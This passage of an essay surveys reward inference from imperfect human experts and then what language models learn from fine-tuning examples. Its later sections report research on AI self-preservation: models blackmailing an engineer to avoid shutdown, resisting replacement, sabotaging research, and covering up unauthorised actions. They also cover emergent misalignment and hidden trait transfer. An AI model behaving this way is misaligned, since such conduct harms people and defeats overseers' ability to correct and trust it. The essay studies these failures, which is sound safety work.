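The assumption that the expert is near-optimal is one of them. If the courier wants to save time, her Friday mistake gives her a suboptimality gap of 0.8 minutes a day. If she wants to waste time, she fails from Monday to Thursday and her gap is 3.2 minutes a day. A declared bound of 1 minute therefore excludes the reversed goal at full strength, but it still allows rewards under which the ring road is better by up to 1.25 minutes. It also allows a reward of zero and a reward for doing whatever she does, because her gap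 is zero under both.

Systematic mistakes look like preferences. A learner that assumes the courier is exactly optimal must infer that the ring road is worth at least 4 extra minutes to her on Fridays, and it will keep making the detour for her. A learner that assumes noisy rationality reaches the same conclusion if the reward may vary by weekday, because fifty Fridays in a row don't look like chance. If the designer instead rules out weekday preferences by requiring the reward to be the same every day, her Friday detours look like random errors on a fifth of trips, and the learner correctly infers that she wants to save time.

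*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. We assume the student wanted to be on time because people usually underestimate how long a task will take. Noisy rationality doesn't account for this tendency, so it can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

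Assuming only that the expert improves with practice is weaker still. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task, and finds that knowing their regret vanishes over time is not generally enough to infer their full preferences. Assuming noisy rationality does give guarantees, but the paper points out that this assumption suits learners badly, because a person who fit it perfectly would already have to know the value of every action.

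### Writing the biases into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built specific biases into the planner and inferred their strength together with the reward. Their agents may hold false beliefs and may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience.

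A hyperbolic discounter can change her mind on the way to a reward. Suppose she divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, with k = 1, and that a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. When the doughnut is three steps away and the café five, their discounted values are 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, the values are 6 and 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. A "naive" agent doesn't anticipate this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

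In one test, an agent ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one, by the longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, since the long route suggests she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) agreed. Both figures are close to even odds, and the comparison tests only whether the model agrees with people. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the agent's beliefs or past choices more often attributed her route to a false belief or a simple preference than to temptation.

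The method assumes that the designer's list includes the expert's actual biases. It could explain the courier's Fridays if the list included false beliefs about road closures, but not if it included only impatience. Even a slightly wrong model of the expert can distort the inferred goal. The method also needs a starting probability for each belief, bias and preference. It excludes the reversed planner because the noise parameter runs from random to perfect choice and can't be negative. Evans and colleagues thus relax the assumption of near-optimality but still assume that their agents try to get what they want.

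An expert's bias can help the learner infer the expert's goals if the learner knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, whereas an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one. Only the optimist's behaviour shows the learner which reward the person prefers.

### Learning the planner from data

To avoid listing biases, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assume that a person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a reversed planner with reversed rewards fits every task as well as the true pair. They therefore add one of two assumptions. One is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, in which case the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents. The other is that the learner knows the reward in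 some of the tasks and can see how the demonstrator pursues it.

Economists use known rewards in a similar way. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving to win a game. If we assume the player wants to win, their choice of serves can reveal their beliefs, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

Shah and colleagues tested their methods on mazes of 14 by 14 squares with simulated demonstrators. Some demonstrators were optimal and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, it knew the reward for 7,000 and had to infer it for the other 1,000. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, averaged over the demonstrators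 in each group.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming a noisily rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns the planner from no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
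| Exact planning program, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Without either extra assumption, the learner earned almost nothing, as the impossibility result would suggest. With one of them, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But when the demonstrator was optimal, the exact program earned 98%, against about 87% for the networks. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. This conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise, even the biased ones. For the noisy ones, the exact program did far worse because it treated their random errors as deliberate choices.

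All the demonstrators were simulated. Shah and colleagues also describe the assumption that a demonstrator has the same bias across many tasks as very strong. Real people often have habits specific to one task. For example, a learner could infer nothing about how the courier plays chess from her false belief about Fridays.

### Learning from people whose goals we know

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. They train it on examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind each. The behaviour can be irrational to any degree, as long as it carries information about the goal.

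The method was tested on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their reward. In one experiment, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less. Other demonstrators reached towards a wrong position, in some cases the mirror image of the right one. The method still inferred good rewards whenever the right position could be worked out from the wrong one. No amount of unlabelled behaviour can rule out the reversed planner, but it is harmless here because the labelled examples reveal the reversal.

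The method also did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' known-reward version on all twelve of their demonstrators. But it can need a lot of labelled data. On the picking task with especially misleading demonstrations, it scored 0.78 with the full training set but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each. When the labels didn't cover every situation the robot might reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks, and the robot learned to exploit them.

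Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and a network able to represent the right answer, the method earns the highest expected reward possible given the available behaviour. The proof requires that the people in training and the people the learner later serves come from the same distribution, with the same relation between goals and behaviour. Training also requires known rewards, which the experimenter sets in a simulation. A company could pay couriers for each minute saved and record how they drive, but it would have to assume that they make the same mistakes when driving for their own reasons.

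Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across people. Suppose 70% of the couriers who take the ring road on Fridays wrongly believe there is a market and would save 4 minutes on the short road, while the other 30% enjoy the view enough to make the ring road better for them by the equivalent of 2 minutes. The average reward favours the short road by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 minutes, so the learner sends every van that way, which corrects the majority's mistake but leaves the couriers who enjoy the view worse off.

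## How wrong is the inferred goal when the model of the expert is slightly wrong?

To infer goals from behaviour, a learner has to assume a model of how the two are linked, and no such model is exactly true of people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that researchers can already detect differences between human data and data generated by the standard models. A model that differs from the true link is called misspecified. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward, designers could start with a rough model and improve it. Whether the errors in the reward stay small depends on the kind of error in the model and on what counts as a small error in a reward.

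### One β for every choice

An analyst can infer only β times the time difference between the roads from the courier's trips on the ring road. An analyst who assumes a β of 0.55 infers a difference of 4 minutes, and one who assumes 1.1 infers 2 minutes. The larger β halves every other inferred difference too, so both analysts rank all policies the same way. The scale matters only if somebody later compares the reward with something measured separately, such as the price of fuel.

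This is harmless only because the same β applies to all her choices. Suppose the courier also decides each morning how to load the van, and loading it in delivery order saves 8 minutes. She chooses her road carefully but loads the van with little thought.

| Choice | True difference | True β | How often she chooses well | Difference inferred with β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 minutes | 0.55 | 90% | 4 minutes |
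| Loading | 8 minutes | 0.1 | 69% | 1.5 minutes |

A learner that pools these choices still infers correctly which road and which loading order are better, but it reverses which of the two choices matters more. If one morning there is time either to load the van properly or to reach the short road before it closes, the learner will choose the short road, saving 4 minutes when proper loading would have saved 8. No other single β would help, because it would scale both differences by the same factor.

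Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study this problem in robotics. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright, but her distance from a nearby laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Their model gives each feature of the task its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ))

where τ is a run, φᵢ(τ) is its total for feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully she attends to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the demonstrations. The robot therefore can't tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. Standard methods assume indifference.

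Merker and colleagues' robot uses simulations to estimate how much each feature would vary if the demonstrator were ignoring it, then looks for features that vary about that much. It tells the person that it is uncertain about these features and asks for new demonstrations with them in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward better than random questions or further unguided demonstrations. The request helps because it raises βᵢ, so any remaining variation is better evidence of indifference.

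### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out in general which errors are harmless. Let f be the assumed link and g the true one. A person with reward R* behaves according to g(R*), and the learner finds some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R is close enough to R*, whatever R* is. (The full definition also requires that f can explain any behaviour that g produces, and that f gives a close enough answer when it is the true link.)

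*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) summarises the results of their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used two standards of "close enough". The weaker standard requires R and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a task is too complex for the learner to find an optimal policy.

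*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test that works for either standard. If an assumed model meets the standard when it is correct, it still meets it when it is wrong, provided the person always behaves as the model would under some other reward equivalent to her own. A wrong β passes this test, because a courier with a β of 0.1 for everything behaves exactly like one with a β of 0.55 for whom every difference is 0.18 times as large. The courier who loads the van half asleep fails the stricter standard but meets the weaker one.

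Skalse and Abate found that the assumption of exact optimality is highly sensitive to errors, while noisy rationality tolerates at least moderate ones. A learner that assumes noisy rationality takes the most frequent action in each situation to be the best. If the courier chooses the best action most often in every situation, the learner gets the optimal policy right, even if her errors follow a completely different formula from the one it assumes. A learner that assumes exact optimality would conclude from a single slip that the worse road is just as good. Noisy rationality still fails when the errors are systematic, as with the courier who takes the ring road every Friday because of a market that has moved.

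### A wrong discount rate

None of the standard models of the expert is robust to an error in the discount factor γ or in the transitions, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is unaffected by potential shaping and scale, so it is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is large, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, where 90 degrees would make them unrelated.

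The proof relies on the fact that potential shaping is guaranteed to leave optimal behaviour unchanged only when it uses the right discount factor. Suppose the courier discounts each leg of her journey by 0.99, but the learner assumes 0.98. One reward that fits her behaviour perfectly under the learner's assumption includes a bonus of 980 minutes for arriving at the school and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. At 0.98, the later penalty counts as 980, so the two cancel. At the true factor, it counts as 990, leaving a net penalty of 10 minutes for driving past the school, which is enough to send the van round the ring road. Reversing both signs gives another reward that fits, but with a net bonus of 10 minutes at the true factor. With larger numbers, the two rewards become almost exact opposites, so at least one of them is about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

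Errors in the learner's model of the transitions distort the inferred goal in the same way. For example, the learner might believe that children cross the short road on 10% of mornings when the true figure is 11%.

These examples depend on enormous hidden rewards. If the designer could rule out potentials above 20 minutes, the same error in γ would shift the comparison by at most 0.2 minutes. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer would have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true reward. The error does no harm if the learner plans with the same wrong γ in an unchanged environment, because the two mistakes cancel, but then the learner could have copied the expert instead. The problem is serious for anyone who wants to know what people value, since published estimates of how much people discount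 the future vary widely.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can produce almost the largest possible error in the reward. This holds for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including noisy rationality. An error that large can still do little harm, because the measure ignores the size of a preference. With a β of 0.55, a courier for whom the short road is better by 0.01 minutes takes it on 50.14% of days, and one for whom it is worse by 0.01 minutes takes it on 49.86%. Confusing the two counts as a maximal error, but if this is the only choice the learner has to make, it loses just 0.01 minutes a day.

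### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a worst case. They measure a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average of log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the person and the model give to the action she takes. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

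Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers, but she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from an interval a trillionth wide next to 1. She still picks from that interval less than once in a thousand tries, so the model is almost right. But if the only recorded choice falls inside it, the learner concludes that she prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, which seems right, because she would need a separate quirk like this at every recorded action.

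Their positive result assumes that one reward fits the data best and that the model is strongly log-concave. This means that if we plot the log-probability of any action against the reward parameter θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then, on average over datasets,

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) · KL

With unlimited data, the true reward can fit the data worse than the inferred reward by at most the KL divergence. If the fit has a downward curvature of at least c, it drops by at least c · d² / 2 at a distance d from its peak, which is the inferred reward. The squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is therefore at most 2 · KL / c.

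Suppose the short road is 4 minutes faster and the courier takes the ring road on 10% of days, but the assumed model predicts 12% for a 4-minute difference. The KL divergence is then about 0.0020. The learner infers a difference of 4.41 minutes, which is 0.41 too high. The constant c is about 0.0223 over this range of differences, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.42 minutes. The bound that Hong and colleagues call linear applies to the squared error, so dividing the KL divergence by 100 divides the bound on the error itself by only 10.

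Log-concavity requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch away from it. Hong and colleagues point out that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate won't make them choose vanilla. But they also give a counterexample, a small grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

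There are bounds on the KL divergence for people who are short-sighted or wrong about the transitions, and in both cases the divergence shrinks to zero with the error. But the bounds can be too large to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and a person who uses a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99, the bound is 500.

Their experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in the model of the expert led to small errors in the inferred reward in every case. In small grids, simulated people chose between a nearby reward and a larger, more dangerous one. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from players who misjudged the physics or were still learning to play.

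Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the pooled recordings to represent human behaviour, then gave the learner models ranging from near-optimal play to the clone itself. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position became more accurate as the model approached the clone. This is good evidence that ordinary human error isn't like the worst case. But the test was fairly easy, because the learner had to infer only one number and every model lay on a direct path from near-optimal play to the clone.

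### Do the two groups disagree?

Their theorems don't conflict, because they make different assumptions and measure error differently. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. This rules out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's result depends on, so no hidden potentials can appear when γ is slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues also measure the distance between the rewards' parameters, whereas Skalse and Abate compare how the rewards rank policies. They object that parameter distance can be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its parameters enormously without changing any decision. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs have nearly the same parameters but favour opposite policies.

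Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to more accurate inferred rewards in practice, but Skalse and Abate doubt that inverse reinforcement learning can reliably reveal human preferences, since no model of people will ever be perfect. I side with Hong and colleagues where the designer can describe the task with a few known features, as in Lunar Lander, and with Skalse and Abate where the aim is to learn someone's values in general. Hong and colleagues warn against relying on their bound when its conditions may not hold. They also offer no guarantee of how well a learner would perform in new environments, because some would amplify even a small error in the reward.

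### Biases that help

*Human irrationality* tested how much a wrong model matters when there are only a few possible rewards. Its simulated people had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over chance events. When the learner wrongly assumed these people were noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't consider the larger, more distant one. The learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

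An approximately right model of the expert was often enough. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. So did assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor for someone who actually looks a fixed number of steps ahead. A wrong discount factor can ruin the inference when any reward function is possible, but in the paper's random test environments the learner had to choose among only 64 reward functions.

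When the learner knew the exact bias, a biased person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. In 20 random environments, this was true of every type of bias tested, at the right strength, except one based on prospect theory (a model of how people perceive gains and losses). The paper also tested a simulated driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. Identifying the reward for certain would have given the learner 1.386 units of information. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave it 0.004, because she merged in much the same way whatever her reward was. Watching one who planned three steps ahead gave it 0.696, because she drove off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise.

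The paper proves that in some cases irrational behaviour reveals the reward completely while rational behaviour reveals nothing about it. It suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. A near-optimal expert is therefore not always the best one to learn goals from, although she is usually the better one to copy. But the learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. The demonstrators were also all simulated, and the paper explains that testing this on real people is difficult because nobody can check the inferred rewards against their true ones.

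### An error that more demonstrations cannot remove

Villin and colleagues, whose method chooses the conditions in which to watch an expert, also considered what happens when the expert doesn't fit their model. They assume that she behaves, in every available condition, like a noisily rational expert with a slightly different reward. The learner's loss is then at most a constant times

(a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (the expert's own suboptimality gap)

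The gap is measured under the expert's true reward, in the worst of the available conditions. More demonstrations bring the learner closer to the reward that fits the expert's behaviour, which is slightly different from her true reward. For example, if a courier always overestimates the delay at a level crossing, the learner will infer that she dislikes the crossing, and more demonstrations will only strengthen that inference.

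A wrong β also adds to the loss in this setting. As in the earlier result, it only rescales the reward, but Villin and colleagues' definition of value includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, and rescaling the reward changes its weight relative to that bonus. The added loss grows with the square of the error in β, so a 20% error adds up to four times as much loss as a 10% error.

This result bounds the damage by how badly the expert performs, so the damage is small when the expert is near-optimal. But the guarantee depends on a single nearby reward explaining her behaviour in all the conditions. If she discounts the future differently from what the learner assumes, there will usually be no such reward.

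### Good predictions from the wrong goal

Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that good predictions of behaviour don't show that a learner has found the true goal, so a designer can't rely on them to detect a bad model. In his example, a shop infers customers' tastes from their purchases but doesn't record the temperature. Suppose a customer buys a cold drink on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days, and half of all days are hot. The shop correctly predicts that she buys a cold drink half the time, but wrongly infers that she is indifferent. She has a strong preference every day, and it depends on the temperature.

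More data of the same kind doesn't help. Steinhardt compares the problem to fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the points come from, and it will be wrong elsewhere however many points there are. He distinguishes this from overfitting, which happens when there is too little data for the complexity of the model. A commenter on his post objects that a sufficiently capable learner would notice the curve and try other models until one fitted. That would work for the curve, and it would work for the shop if the shop started recording the temperature.

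Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred goal by its predictions in a wide range of situations, including ones that haven't occurred. The shop's model would fail this test in the first heatwave, when it would predict cold drinks on half the days instead of 90%. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since we usually can't observe what people would do in situations that haven't occurred. A wrong goal can also pass the test, because a model that reverses the person's goal and assumes the person acts against it would predict every action correctly. He therefore goes too far when he claims that any part of a goal that could affect some action must match reality to pass. The test can still expose many wrong goals once the designer has assumed that people generally try to get what they want.

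## What does a language model take from examples of good behaviour?

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model only has to predict each next token in the examples, so it doesn't need to infer the goal behind the answers. But users will give it prompts that the examples don't cover, and the training loss doesn't depend on how it answers those. Many rules fit the same examples, as the courier's holiday record fits both "save time" and "save time and avoid children". The model's answers to new prompts depend on which of these rules it has learned.

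### Following the guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order chosen at random for each run. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to copy its path. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and kept losing points, although its inputs included the rewards it had just received. It would have done better by standing still, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

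Throughout training, following the bot had meant visiting the spheres in the right order. The agent had kept its skills, since it still found its way around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only when a model could achieve the intended goal under new conditions but behaves as if it had a different one. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

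This can happen even when the training data distinguish the two goals. In another of their tests, agents earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them. They could also pick up shields, which protected them but earned nothing. One agent trained only in runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on long runs. Training on runs of 100 steps was enough to prevent this. The rewards in the short runs already showed that shields had no value of their own, but an agent that always favoured shields still did well there, so training did little to correct it.

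Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, made a similar mistake after ten examples in its prompt. In each example, a user wanted the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever you don't know" and the rule "ask at least one question before you answer". The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, so the examples seem to have outweighed that instruction.

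### Copying the style of a better model

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned small models (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

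The copies, however, did no better than their starting models on tests of academic knowledge, facts from Wikipedia and programming, and sometimes did worse. Training on more examples didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. Asked about two reinforcement learning methods, the best copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

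The main cause here is probably missing knowledge rather than ambiguous examples. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had absorbed far more knowledge from the web than the smaller models had, and that a set of examples perhaps a thousandth the size of the original training data could not make up the difference. Every example shows how ChatGPT lays out an answer, but a particular fact may appear in only one example or in none. ChatGPT could answer confidently because it often knew the answer, and the smaller models learned the confidence without the knowledge. The guarantees for copying don't cover this case, because they assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

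Copying worked much better on a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the Wikipedia test, and a model trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer briefly, since the test counts only exact matches and brief answers match more often.

Crowd workers rated the copies close to ChatGPT, but the copies were far less accurate. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that raters without expert knowledge or much time missed the errors.

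### The same examples, two different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly that examples can leave a model's values undetermined. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things in one case and for American things in the other. They then gave both models identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the preferences without explaining them.

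The model trained on the affordability documents later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations fit both values equally well, so the earlier training determined which one each model learned.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what happened, although a network doesn't calculate with it:

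new odds = old odds × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B)

If A is a liking for affordable things and B a liking for American things, the fraction is 1 and the examples leave the odds between A and B unchanged. But the examples can still favour either value over having no such value. Suppose the documents leave the odds at one to four that a model favours affordable things in general. Suppose also that a model with this value always picks the cheaper cheese, and a model without it does so half the time. Five conversations that all favour the cheaper cheese then multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which makes them eight to one. This fits another result from the experiment, that the documents had less effect without the cheese conversations.

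### Right actions, with and without the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would stop this behaviour. Most of their comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

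The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. For a second set, they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, then deleted the instructions before training. The answers in this set were more likely to discuss ethics openly. In a third set, a user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

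| Examples used for training | Million tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right action | 30 | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right action with ethical reasoning | 29 | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data made up of dilemmas like the tests, and the improvement carried over better to other situations. Training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader automated audit. On an older version of that audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score of the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on cases like the test, because this lowers the misbehaviour score on the test and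 makes the remaining problems harder to detect. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

Their explanation is that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action alone. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, since the assistant acted correctly in both sets. But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The most important step in producing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no training. The rewriting may have changed what the answers advised as well as the reasons they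 gave.

Earlier training also explains part of the problem. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the assistant had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned before, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They then trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none written to target the test situations. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. It must come from changing what the model expects of an AI in general, because these texts don't demonstrate how to respond to a prompt.

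However, the model did not fully adopt the character in the documents. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned some facts about Claude that it didn't apply to itself.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in other companies' models. Their documents explained why an AI should accept its own replacement, and their examples were single exchanges in which the assistant behaved well. In tests where an email agent discovers that the company may replace it, the documents and examples together cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Examples with written reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 such examples, though, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero, so a large enough set of examples with reasoning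 can sometimes replace the documents.

They also took a list of five rules and either explained the values behind each one or added many detailed sub-rules. Both changes reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at reducing cases where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of these cases fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

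Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents don't contradict the results on advice and stories, since Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As that ability grows, a good explanation in an answer becomes weaker evidence of why the model gave that answer.

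### Narrow examples with broad effects

Training a model on examples of one behaviour can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a coding request with code that had a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

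In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code had the same kinds of flaw, but the trained model still behaved almost entirely normally on the other questions. So the flaws alone can't explain the change, which depended on what the exchange implied about the assistant. In the original examples, the assistant was putting users at risk without telling them.

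The examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm people". Training moved the model partly towards the broad rule, although most of its answers remained harmless. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, with up to 40% of the models' answers misaligned.

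The broad rule seems to come from prior training, since the model had already read about many villains before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such fine-tuning. A pattern associated with morally dubious characters had become stronger, and adjusting it could increase or reduce the harmful answers. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

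Examples of advice about ethical dilemmas may have worked on Claude in the same way. They fit both "give principled advice" and "be principled", and learning the broader rule would explain why Claude behaved better when it had to act, even though the examples only showed it giving advice. This is plausible, but the results don't establish it.

### Traits that the examples never mention

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the lists. The student started as the same model without the instruction, and after fine-tuning it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from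 12%. A teacher that had become hostile after training on insecure code also passed on some of that hostility through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

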